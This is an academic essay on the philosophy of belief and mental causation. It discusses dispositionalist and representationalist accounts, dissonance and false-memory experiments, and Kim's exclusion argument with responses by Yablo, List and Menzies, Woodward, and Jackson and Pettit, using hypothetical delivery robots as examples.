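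They add that the absolute time a person takes to answer does not show whether she stored the answer or inferred it. She may take longer to remember an old password she stored than to work out whether there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush, a question she had never considered. They predict only that inference adds time, other things being equal.

If the prediction is right, it counts against some kinds of mechanism. The table robot looks up every answer, so all its answers would take about the same time. The map robot could report at once that the short corridor is blocked, but it would have to search its list to find out whether there is a route from the kitchen to the archive. A difference in people's response times would therefore suggest that they, like the map robot, store some things and work out others. It would not show that they store sentences,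 since the same difference would appear if they read some answers off an inner map and calculated the rest.

But the reply conflicts with everyday speech, in which someone who has known for years that there are eight planets has also believed for years that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum must say that she did not literally believe it until she first worked it out. Dispositionalists can follow everyday speech here, because she was always disposed to agree.

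### The belief that sent Cynthia to the fridge

Schwitzgebel argues that representationalism has more trouble with what he calls the problem of causal specification. In his example, Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge. She also believes that there is beer in the door of the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles, and that there is probably some cheap beer where her roommate usually puts it. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are

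10<sup>9</sup> = 1,000,000,000

of them. If beliefs are separate stored sentences that cause actions, there must be a fact about exactly which of the billion sentences made her stand up. It might have been one of them, or 37, or 814,406. Schwitzgebel thinks this is absurd. Nobody who explained Cynthia's behaviour by her belief that there was beer in the fridge would be wrong because a brain scanner had picked out a sentence about Lucky Lager in the door.

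A representationalist could instead suppose that Cynthia has a single complex representation, perhaps a map of the kitchen with labels and some allowance for uncertainty. Schwitzgebel answers that too much follows from such a representation. If the map contains a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but Cynthia may not know any geometry. She also could not attend to the whole map whenever she wanted a drink. If only part of it guided her, the representationalist would have to say which part, and that raises the earlier problem again.

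The distinction between standing and tacit beliefs weakens this argument. Cynthia may have only a few representations about the beer and be able to derive the other descriptions from them. Which of the few made her stand up would then be an ordinary question about a mechanism. The same kind of question has a definite answer for the map robot, because an engineer can trace a right turn to one mark in the list. Most people don't know the answer for Cynthia, just as they don't know which neurons moved her legs.

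Schwitzgebel's argument works better against the idea that everyday descriptions name these causes exactly. If a representation of Lucky Lager in the door guided Cynthia, then "she believes there is beer in the fridge" described the cause only loosely, since the same words would have fitted many other representations equally well. A friend explaining her behaviour may intend no more than that. Schwitzgebel treats the matter as partly open. In his post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he imagines a day when scientists can point to the structure that someone has if she believes that her daughter is at school, and writes, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism."

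### Whether people believe what they read before they reject it

Psychologists have studied how beliefs begin and change, and representationalists often cite their work. One dispute is over what happens when someone reads a statement. On the theory named after Descartes, she first understands it and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgment. On the theory named after Spinoza, which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived, she believes it as soon as she understands it, and can reject it only afterwards. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Spinozans think acceptance is automatic, while rejection takes effort, attention and working memory.

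A natural way to test the theory is therefore to put people under mental load, such as by giving them a second task at the same time. If Spinozans are right, a busy person who learns that some statements are true and others are false should tend to believe the false ones, because she lacks the attention to reject them, and should be less likely to reject the true ones. If acceptance and rejection take the same kind of effort, there is no reason to expect this imbalance. The encyclopedia treats the choice between the two theories as an open question.

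Clear evidence for the Spinozan view would reveal more about the order of events than about what a belief is. It would fit the idea that reading a statement stores a representation of it, which stays there until something marks it as false. But it would also fit a dispositionalist account, in which reading a statement immediately changes what a person is disposed to say and do, and undoing the change takes effort.

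Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the "sleeper effect" is harder for dispositionalists to explain. Someone rejects a claim in a newspaper she distrusts, but over the following weeks she forgets where it came from and comes to believe it more. They find it unclear how a disposition could grow stronger without ever being exercised. However, dispositions often do. A rubber band left in a drawer becomes more brittle because its molecules change, even if nobody stretches it. The sleeper effect suggests that something inside the person lasts and changes, and a dispositionalist can accept that without calling it a sentence.

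### A boring task and an unpopular essay

According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to notice that their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and they change their minds to escape the feeling. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, a task designed to be boring, and then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. The people who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did.

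Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to a conflict between beliefs. The people paid $20 knew that they had lied but had a good reason for it. The people paid $1 believed that they were good people and that they had lied for almost nothing. They unconsciously resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which meant they had not really lied. On this explanation, beliefs are inner items that interact because of what they mean.

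Later versions of the experiment varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much money they received. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students to write in favour of banning alcohol on campus, which the students opposed. Those who had a free choice changed their minds much more than those who did not, but the study had only 30 students, ten in each group.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment, with improvements, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*). They recruited 4,898 students and analysed the answers of 3,822. In nearly every laboratory, the unpopular policy was an increase in tuition fees. One group had to list arguments for the policy. A second group did the same after the experimenter reminded them that doing so was completely up to them. A third group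 got the same reminder but wrote about other policies the university might consider. Most students had given their opinion of the unpopular policy in a survey at least a week earlier.

| Average rating | Chose to argue for the policy | Had to argue for the policy | Chose to write about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
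| Change in support since the survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Feeling conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. The difference between the first two groups in support for the policy was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The corresponding effect in Croyle and Cooper's experiment was 2.40. Arguing for the policy rather than writing about something else did make a small difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

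Vaidis and colleagues offer two explanations of that small difference. The inconsistency alone might cause dissonance, whether or not people have a choice, and the students who argued for the policy did feel more conflicted. Or the students might have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons to support the policy. The data on feelings give little support to the first explanation, because among students who chose to argue for the policy, those who felt more conflicted ended up supporting it less. However, the researchers caution that they did not design the study to investigate the role of feelings.

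Critics replied that the students who had no choice still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that the corresponding groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and that psychologists had counted those results as evidence for the theory. Most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 25 people per group. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance. No one in this project repeated the experiment with the knobs.

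The failure to find an effect of choice matters for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum because such an effect would have been evidence of a mechanism that responds to a contradiction between "I freely argued for this" and "I am against this". The small effect that remains is not evidence of that mechanism. Thinking of arguments might add new sentences to a student's stock of beliefs or shift her dispositions in some other way, and the ratings would be the same in either case. These results therefore do not favor stored states or structured sentences over rival explanations.

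Another kind of dissonance experiment is arguably better evidence for stored states. People rank a dozen music albums, choose one of two that they ranked almost equally, and then rank them all again. They tend to move the chosen album up and the other one down. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that the effect is larger in people with amnesia, who can't form new conscious memories. If so, the choice leaves a lasting trace that doesn't depend on remembering it. But the choice may just reveal a slight preference people already had, which would show up in the second ranking without any change of mind.

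### Mice that feared the wrong chamber

In all these experiments, researchers infer what is inside people from what they say and do. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, instead manipulated neurons in mice directly. Active neurons in these mice produced a light-sensitive protein unless the animals' food contained a certain drug, so the researchers could choose when to label cells. They could then switch the labelled cells on by shining light into the brain through a fibre.

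The main experiment went as follows:

1. With the drug withdrawn, a mouse explored chamber A, where nothing unpleasant happened. This labelled the cells that were active there.
2. The mouse went back on the drug, so that no more cells would be labelled.
3. The next day, the researchers gave it electric shocks to the feet in a different chamber, B, while using light to reactivate the cells from chamber A.
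4. Over the next two days, they put the mouse back in chamber A and also in a new chamber, C.

The mice froze in chamber A, a sign of fear, although they had never received a shock there. They froze no more than usual in chamber C. Mice did not show this fear of chamber A if their labelled cells did not respond to light or if they received the shocks without the light. When the researchers instead labelled the cells active in chamber C, the mice froze in C and not in A. In another version of the experiment, mice that could move between two chambers avoided the one associated with the cells that were active during the shocks.

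The method worked in one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, but not in a neighbouring part, CA1. The sets of cells that different chambers activated overlapped by about 1% in the dentate gyrus and about 30% in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may rely more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active. They also discuss an earlier study in which other researchers labelled and reactivated cells across the whole forebrain. Those mice did not show more fear in either chamber alone, but did when the researchers combined the two.

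Some critics doubt that experiments of this kind show anything about memory. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* argues that when light makes a mouse freeze, the light may be producing fear directly, or the mouse may have stopped because it noticed something odd. This objection is fair for experiments in which the light is on while the mouse freezes, but less persuasive for the test in chamber A, where the mice froze at the sight and smell of the chamber itself. The review *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* raises the narrower concern that artificial reactivation may not involve the same content as natural remembering.

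Later work suggests that it matters which cells researchers label. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, researchers labelled cells in mice at different moments of the same training session. Reactivating cells labelled during shock or freezing made the mice freeze, but reactivating cells labelled before the shock, or when the mice were not freezing, did not, even though the number of labelled cells was similar. Most of this research concerns fear, and *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, notes that the field's main principles come almost exclusively from studies of unpleasant memories.

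Of the experiments here, the false-memory one gives the best support for a stored state. The researchers selected cells by what had activated them, left them alone for a day, and then used them to change how the mouse responded to one chamber, chamber A. A dispositionalist can accept the result by saying that the researchers changed the physical basis of the mouse's dispositions, but she can't say that the mouse's fear of chamber A had no particular inner cause.

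The experiment is not evidence that the brain stores beliefs as sentences. People would naturally say that the mouse believes "chamber A is dangerous", which has a subject and a predicate, but the mouse's brain may contain nothing that corresponds to each of them separately. Stronger connections between the cells for chamber A and the cells that produce fear would be enough to make the mouse freeze, just as the charge in its capacitor is enough to make the circuit robot turn right.

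## Whether higher-level descriptions can name causes

The mice in the false-memory experiment froze in chamber A because of changes in their brains. An observer could also say they froze because they were afraid of the chamber. It isn't obvious how both explanations can be right, since the brain cells seem to do everything needed to stop the legs. The same doubt arises about Maria's belief that the last bus leaves at ten, and about what the delivery robots know. Philosophers first argued over whether reasons can be causes, and later over whether they can still be causes if physical events already account for every movement.

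### Having a reason and acting for it

In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that giving someone's reason for an action was not a way of giving its cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held this even about "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". One of their arguments went like this:

1. A cause and its effect are logically distinct, so that neither implies the other.
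2. A reason and the action it explains are not logically distinct. Part of what it means to want the light on is to be ready to do what one thinks will turn it on.
3. So reasons do not cause actions.

Donald Davidson, who did the most to change other philosophers' minds, replied in 1963 that this argument confuses events with descriptions of them. If a spark caused a fire, then "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the spark still caused the fire. Similarly, the word "sunburn" mentions the sun, but the sun still caused the skin damage.

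Davidson admitted that some explanations are nearly empty because the cause is defined by its effect. "The sugar dissolved because it was soluble" explains little, since being soluble just means dissolving when placed in a liquid. But no single test of this kind defines a desire, because someone who wants something also shows it in her feelings and in actions other than the one she is explaining.

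Davidson's main argument was that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Maria leaves a party. She wants to catch the last bus, and she also wants to get away from a boring guest. Either desire would justify leaving, yet she may have left because of the guest and not the bus. Davidson thought the difference must lie in which reason caused her to leave, and he challenged his opponents to give some other account of the word "because".

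A dispositionalist might answer that Maria left because of the guest if she would have stayed without him. But this comes close to conceding that the explanation is causal, since some theories define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

Davidson did not claim that a desire and belief are the reason for whatever behavior they cause. Suppose Maria wants an excuse to go home and believes that dropping a tray of glasses would give her one. The thought makes her so nervous that she drops the tray. Her desire and belief caused her to drop it, but she did not drop it for any reason.

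### Davidson's anomalous monism

Critics also objected that causes require laws, and that no exact laws predict what people with a given reason will do. Davidson replied that there must be a law, but that it need not describe the events in the same words as the causal claim. He imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages, even though one event caused the other.

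In a later essay he used the same idea to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
2. Events related as cause and effect fall under a strict law, meaning one that can be stated precisely and without escape clauses.
3. There are no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events.

Suppose Maria's noticing the time caused her legs to move. By the second claim, some strict law covers these two events. By the third, that law does not describe the first event as a noticing, so it must describe the event in physical terms. The noticing is therefore a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. On this view, there is only one kind of event, but mental descriptions of events do not fit into strict laws, so there is token identity without type identity.

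Davidson largely assumed the first two claims and argued for the third. Like Chisholm and Geach, he pointed out that how someone acts on a belief depends on her other beliefs and desires, so observers cannot attribute beliefs to her one at a time. An interpreter also has to find most of a person's beliefs consistent, and must be ready to revise any attribution as more evidence comes in. Physical descriptions do not have to meet this standard of rationality, so Davidson did not expect mental and physical descriptions to match exactly. He said he could offer nothing that deserved to be called a proof of this.

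Many philosophers objected that Davidson's theory makes mental properties causally irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes the problem as how something mental could cause what it does "qua mental", or because it is mental. Suppose that a birthday present falls off a shelf and breaks a vase. Its weight contributed to the damage, but its being a present did not. On Davidson's theory, strict laws underlie all causation and involve only physical properties. The fact that a belief is about a bus then seems as irrelevant to what the belief causes as being a present was to the broken vase.

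People can easily tell that the vase broke because of the parcel's weight and not because of the occasion. If the parcel had been a delivery of office paper of the same weight, the vase would still have broken, and if it had been a feather, the vase would have survived. This counts against a reply Davidson could make, that causation relates events however anyone describes them, so it makes no sense to ask which of an event's properties caused the effect. To defend Maria's belief as a cause, one has to show that its supposed effect depended on it as the breaking depended on the weight.

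### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that the threat to mental causes does not depend on Davidson's views about laws. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes him as writing that the problem doesn't require "much heavy-duty metaphysics" and comes from the ordinary idea of a causal explanation. Applied to Maria, the argument runs as follows:

1. Believing that the last bus leaves at ten is a different property from any physical property, since creatures with very different brains could share the belief.
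2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Some state of Maria's brain was enough to make her legs move.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, unless the event is overdetermined. A prisoner's death is overdetermined if two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot.
4. People's movements are not overdetermined in this way whenever they act on their beliefs.
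5. So Maria's belief did not cause her legs to move.

Kim's target is non-reductive physicalism, the view that every mental state has a physical realisation but mental properties are not physical properties. According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim accepted that there are mental causes and therefore rejected non-reductive physicalism, rather than concluding that beliefs cause nothing. This fits his view that mental states can be reduced to physical states separately for each species.

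The main responses differ over which step they reject.

| Response | Step it rejects | What it implies about the circuit robot's right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | In this robot, knowing that the corridor is blocked is having a charged capacitor, so there is only one cause |
| Non-physical minds | 2 | Something that is not physical helps to turn the wheels |
| Harmless overdetermination | 4 | The charge and the knowledge are both causes, but not by coincidence |
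| Difference-making | 3 | The knowledge can be a cause even though the charge is sufficient |
| Program explanation | None | Only the charge causes the turn, but the knowledge still explains it |
| Epiphenomenalism | None | The knowledge has no effects |

The second response fails for the robot, because its engineer can trace every step from the sensor to the wheels. The third is more plausible. Each shot from the firing squad could have occurred without the other, so it would be strange if every death involved two of them. But if Maria's brain state guarantees her belief, it is no coincidence that the two occur together. The response still leaves open what the belief contributes.

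The third step of the argument also seems to rule out far more than beliefs as causes. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger gives the example of virologists who attribute a spike in infections to cold weather because it keeps people indoors, where viruses spread more easily. Each infection also has a sufficient molecular cause. If this meant that crowding indoors caused none of the infections, most people would sooner doubt the principle than the virologists' explanation.

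### The pigeon that pecked at red

Stephen Yablo gave the best-known example against the principle in 1992. In the version in *Proportionality* (2021), a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. An experimenter shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. The question is whether she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet.

A few more trials would suggest that the target's redness contributed to Sophie's pecking, although Kim's principle implies that it did nothing because being scarlet was enough to make her peck. She would still have pecked at another shade of red, such as crimson or brick red, but not at a different colour, such as blue.

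Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it is specific enough to bring the effect about but no more specific than that. He thought the redness of the target was at least the better cause to name. He also made the stronger claim that redness, rather than scarlet, caused Sophie to peck. The weaker claim is easier to accept, since someone who mentions scarlet is right that it was enough to make her peck, but leaves out that other reds would have worked too.

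He suggested that a mental state is related to the brain state that realises it as red is to scarlet. *Proportionality* doesn't depend on this comparison, and *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that the comparison fails on two common accounts of the mind, token identity theories and dispositional theories. One difficulty is that scarlet and crimson differ in colour, the respect in which both are red, while the map robot's mark and the circuit robot's charge differ in many ways but not in what the robots know about the corridor.

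### When the higher-level state alone makes the difference

A more general version of Yablo's idea needs only claims about what would have happened. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), propose that a property F makes the difference to G if it meets two conditions:

1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
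2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Their example is a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition for naming the cause, because patients who take 100 mg stay ill. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because patients who take 200 mg also recover. Only "at least 150 mg" meets both.

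The same reasoning applies to the circuit robot. Suppose it turns right at the stripe whenever its capacitor holds at least 3 volts, and this morning the capacitor held 4.2. Holding exactly 4.2 volts was sufficient for the turn but did not make the difference, since 4.1 volts would have had the same result. If holding 3 volts or more counts as this robot's knowledge that the corridor is blocked, then its knowledge did make the difference, because without it the robot would have turned left.

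On this account, something can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it makes no difference, because he would not have become pregnant anyway. Under Kim's principle, anything sufficient for an effect competes with other causes of it, so List and Menzies reject the principle. In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake distinguishes Kim's principle from the principle that a state and its realiser can never both make the difference to the same effect.

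List and Menzies find that this second principle is true of some systems and false of others. Suppose that a mental state makes the difference to some behaviour. The mental state counts as a cause and its realiser does not if the behaviour would still have occurred in at least some of the most similar situations where something else realised the same mental state. They call such a causal relation "realization-insensitive". If instead every small change in the realiser would have prevented the behaviour, both count as causes.

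List and Menzies illustrate the first case with research by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes which target the animal plans to reach for. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different firing sequences can have the same average rate. So if a monkey reaches for a piece of fruit, a slightly different sequence would presumably have realised the same intention and led to the same movement. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the exact sequence, made the difference.

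The recordings show that averages predict reaching fairly well, but they do not show what a monkey would have done if someone had altered the sequence and kept the average the same. It is reasonable to guess that the monkey would have reached the same way, but an experiment could show that this is wrong.

The more specific state can also exclude the general one as a cause. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson, the target's being crimson would cause her to peck and its being red would not, since she would ignore a scarlet target. Suppose a higher charge makes the circuit robot turn more sharply. At 4.2 volts it turns right and clips a waste-paper bin it would have missed at anything below 4. Its knowledge makes the difference to its turning right but not to its hitting the bin, because it could have known just as much at 3.5 volts and missed. Whether a higher-level description names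 the cause therefore depends on which effect we want to explain.

Whether a property makes the difference also depends on which alternatives we count as relevant. If the experimenter has only two cards, one scarlet and one blue, then Sophie would have seen the blue card if she had not seen the scarlet one, and she would not have pecked. In that case, being red and being scarlet both make the difference. List and Menzies accept that the choice of alternatives varies with context and between sciences. They suggest that sciences such as psychology usually look for relations that hold even when the physical realiser changes.

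Kim would not have accepted this as a refutation. He thought that a cause generates or produces its effect, and List and Menzies quote him as calling this a stronger relation than mere dependence. They answer that he never explained production, and that if it amounts to being sufficient in a wide range of circumstances, the man's pill would count as a cause too. But Kim could say that the pill doesn't produce anything relevant, because no process leads from it to the man's not being pregnant. A process does lead from the charge to the wheels. If causing requires such a process, the case against Kim's principle is much weaker.

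### What to hold fixed when changing a belief

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation starts from experiments. Roughly, X causes Y if intervening on X can change Y, where an intervention changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, so the needle's position doesn't cause storms. Maria's belief about when the last bus leaves does seem to be a cause of her leaving, because if a friend convinces her that the bus now leaves at eleven, she sits down again.

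Michael Baumgartner objected that, under Woodward's original rules, this is not a proper test of the belief:

1. To test whether Maria's belief causes her to leave, one must change it while holding fixed every other cause of her leaving that is not on the path from the belief.
2. The brain state that realises the belief is such a cause.
3. The belief cannot change unless the brain state does, leaving aside cases such as Twin Earth.
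4. So nobody could ever intervene on the belief, and by Woodward's own theory it causes nothing.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistakes about what an investigator should control for. A doctor testing a drug keeps her patients' diets the same because diet separately affects their health. The realiser of a belief is not separate from the belief in that way. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable must leave its realisers unchanged.

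A sack of potatoes shows why this answer is sensible. To find out whether the sack's weight makes a shelf collapse, an engineer would add or remove potatoes. It would be absurd to ask her to change the total weight without changing the potatoes. But her result will be clear only if the collapse depends only on the total weight. If it also matters whether an extra kilogram sits at the front or the back, "add a kilogram" describes several interventions with different results. Likewise, telling Maria about a new timetable properly tests the effect of her belief only if all the brain states that could realise the new belief would lead her to stay.

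Some philosophers have pressed the objection using causal Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows represent causal relations among variables and place limits on how their probabilities depend on one another. Alexander Gebharter has argued that the theory of such networks supports Kim. The difficulty is easy to see if *n* is the state of Maria's brain, *m* her belief and *b* her leaving. Since *n* settles *m*,

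P(*b* | *n*, *m*) = P(*b* | *n*)

Once we know the state of her brain, also knowing what she believes doesn't help us predict whether she will leave. A causal diagram therefore doesn't seem to need an arrow from her belief to her behaviour.

The same equation holds for the sack. Given the weight of each potato, the total adds no information about whether the shelf will collapse, yet nobody would say that the sack's weight is irrelevant to the collapse. Kim could answer that the sack's weight is the combined weight of the potatoes, so the two do not compete as causes. That is fair, but the dispute then returns to the first premise of his argument, about whether beliefs are identical to physical states. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) defends Woodward's approach against Gebharter. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*,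 set out what they consider the strongest version of the objection and propose a way to overcome it.

### Program explanation

Frank Jackson, who had argued alongside Prior and Pargetter that dispositions cause nothing, worked out a compromise with Philip Pettit. They agreed with Kim that only the lower-level state produces the effect, but held that a higher-level property can explain the effect by ensuring that some lower-level state is present to produce it.

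In one of Jackson and Pettit's examples, someone heats water in a closed glass flask until the flask cracks. A particular group of molecules struck the glass hard enough to break it, but the water's high temperature made it almost certain that some molecules would. If those had missed, others would have cracked the flask soon afterwards. Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, much as a computer program ensures that a machine goes through certain steps, though electrical events inside the machine carry them out.

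On their view, a robot's knowledge about the crates "programs for" a right turn. In the map robot, this knowledge ensures that some voltage in a memory cell will lead the planner to choose the long corridor. In the circuit robot, it ensures that the capacitor will be charged to at least 3 volts. Someone who knew only the exact voltage would know what produced the turn, but not that the robot would have turned right at many other voltages.

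List and Menzies would agree with all of these claims about what the robots would have done. They disagree with Jackson and Pettit about whether such facts make the knowledge a cause, but the disagreement may not matter much for predicting or repairing a robot.

But if the word "cause" is kept for what produces an effect, the charge in the capacitor doesn't cause the turn either. The charge is a surplus of electrons on one plate, and many arrangements of electrons would give the same 4.2 volts, so by the same reasoning the charge only programs for the turn, and the electrons produce it. If the same reasoning applies at every lower level, nothing outside fundamental physics causes anything, and beliefs are no worse off in this respect than charges, molecules and neurons.

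### A robot with nine switches

Difference-making also shows how knowledge could be a cause without being any particular part of the agent. Suppose a fourth engineer replaces the capacitor with nine switches, which all flip to "on" when the robot meets the crates. At the stripe, the robot turns right if at least five are on and left otherwise. Some switches are faulty, and by afternoon only seven are still on.

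No single switch makes the difference, because switching off any one of the seven would leave six on and the robot would still turn right. The exact arrangement doesn't make the difference either, because without it the robot would probably have had six or eight switches on and still turned right. Of the 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible arrangements, 256 lead to a right turn, and these are the ones with most of the switches on. If knowing that the short corridor is blocked consists in having most of the switches on, then the robot's knowledge meets both of List and Menzies's conditions.

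Kim could say that in this robot the knowledge is identical with the majority, and Jackson and Pettit could say that the knowledge programs for the turn while currents through the seven switches produce it. On any of these views, the staff give a good causal explanation when they say that the robot turned right because it knew about the crates. An engineer who opened the robot up would still find no single component that was the knowledge.

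The table robot also passes the test, which suggests that the test is easy to pass. Most of the rows its pointer might have reached after meeting the crates lead to a right turn, and the rows for days without crates lead to a left turn. If we choose suitable alternatives, we can say that its knowledge made the difference. This shows that a description can pick out what made the difference, whatever the underlying process is. It doesn't answer Block, who denied that looking up responses is thinking.

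A description can also pass the test and explain almost nothing. "The robot is in a state that makes it turn right at the fork" meets both conditions, but it is no more informative than saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble. "It knows that the short corridor is blocked" is not much better for the circuit robot and the robot with nine switches, because in each, the record of the crates affects only that one turn. It is more informative about the map robot, whose record of the crates also affects its route to the archive and its way home if someone moves the mailroom.

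Maria's belief explains still more, from her glances at the clock to her leaving at ten to ten. If a friend tells her about the new timetable, all of this behavior changes at once, in ways that depend on what else she wants that evening. Such a change would be good evidence that her belief makes a difference to what she does. The evidence would be just as good if the belief were spread across her brain, as the majority is spread across the switches.

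## Whether folk psychology requires discrete inner causes, and what follows if there are none

If Maria's brain worked like the robot with nine switches, no single part of it would be her belief about the bus. Her friends could treat this as a detail about how her beliefs are stored. Eliminativists, considering a similar possibility, have concluded that nobody believes anything. According to the philosopher William Lycan, no one accepts this conclusion without qualification, but several people have called it a good bet.

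### Churchland's case against an old theory

The best-known case for eliminativism comes from Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. In outline:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory about what causes behaviour.
2. We should judge a theory by how much it explains, whether it keeps improving and how well it fits with neighbouring sciences.
3. Folk psychology does badly on all three counts.
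4. So there is a serious chance that neuroscience will replace it, and that beliefs will turn out not to exist.

Churchland supported the first step by comparing two laws. In physics, anything with mass *m* that experiences a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. In folk psychology, anyone who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. The two laws work alike, except that the first has blanks for numbers and the second has blanks for propositions. On this view, Maria's friends ascribe beliefs to her as a hypothesis to explain what she does. She uses the same theory when she looks into her own mind, so her certainty that she has beliefs could be as mistaken as the old certainty that the heavens turn around the Earth every day.

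Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology fails to explain mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, and how people catch a ball on the run, among other things. He also thought it had hardly improved since Sophocles, 25 centuries ago. People once used it to explain the wind and the sea by their moods, and in his view it has only been applied to fewer things since. Meanwhile, he argued, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have grown together into one account of the human animal, which does not include beliefs.

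These complaints differ in strength. Folk psychology's failure to explain sleep shows only that it is narrow, not that it is false. The charge of stagnation would be more serious if most people used folk psychology for research, but they use it for everyday tasks such as arranging dinner. Psychologists who do use the concept of belief in research have produced theories that the ancient Greeks did not have, such as cognitive dissonance. Folk psychology's isolation from neuroscience is harder to dismiss, although Fodor's argument from multiple realisation would explain it.

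Churchland answered with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists thought that metals were shiny and melted when heated because they contained a spirit called mercury. Suppose that, when modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist had redefined "ensouled by mercury" as the functional state of being disposed to shine, melt and combine with other substances in certain ways. Many different materials could realise that state, so he could have claimed that chemistry was no threat to alchemy. Any bad theory could be defended in the same way. Churchland was right that multiple realisation is no evidence for folk psychology, because it explains why a good theory might not reduce to neuroscience but doesn't show that the theory is good.

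### Success, practice and self-refutation

The obvious evidence for beliefs is that folk psychology works. Churchland granted that people predict each other remarkably well, but suspected that they owed some of this to applying the theory selectively and forcing interpretations to fit. Alchemists could do useful things with metals too, mostly because of tricks they had learned as apprentices rather than because of their theory. But this parallel is weak, because the Earthling in Dennett's contest could predict that a bottle of wine would arrive without any apprenticeship in Mrs Gardner's habits. The Earthling needed only an idea of what she had asked for and what her guests now knew and wanted. Success of this kind is strong evidence that belief talk tracks something real, but much weaker evidence of separate inner items, because a pattern in behaviour would be enough to make the predictions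 succeed.

Other critics deny that folk psychology is a theory. Bogdan (2015) regards it as a biologically and socially rooted practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and therefore as not committed to any particular design of the mind. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, likewise rejects the idea that our everyday understanding of people is a theory in which beliefs are states that cause actions. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that the phrase is ambiguous in a way that matters for eliminativism. It can mean whatever information people use in their heads to predict each other, or the account of the mind implicit in what they say.

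If Newell's receptionist predicts the robot's turn by imagining herself in its place, she may have no theory that could be false. But she also says that the robot turned right *because* it knew about the crates, and that claim could be false however she arrived at it. Calling folk psychology a practice rather than a theory therefore doesn't fully protect it, since people engaged in a practice can still make false claims.

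A related defence is that folk psychology describes how people ought to think, so their lapses don't count against it. Churchland replied that the law about believing *q* relies on logical relations between propositions just as the gas law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, and that this doesn't make the gas law a claim about how gases ought to behave. Some laws of folk psychology also describe nothing admirable, such as the law that people who desperately want something are usually devastated when they learn they won't get it.

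The boldest objection is that eliminativism refutes itself:

1. "There are no beliefs" is meaningful only if the person who says it is expressing a belief.
2. If it is true, nobody has any beliefs to express.
3. So if it is true, it is meaningless, and a meaningless sentence can't be true.

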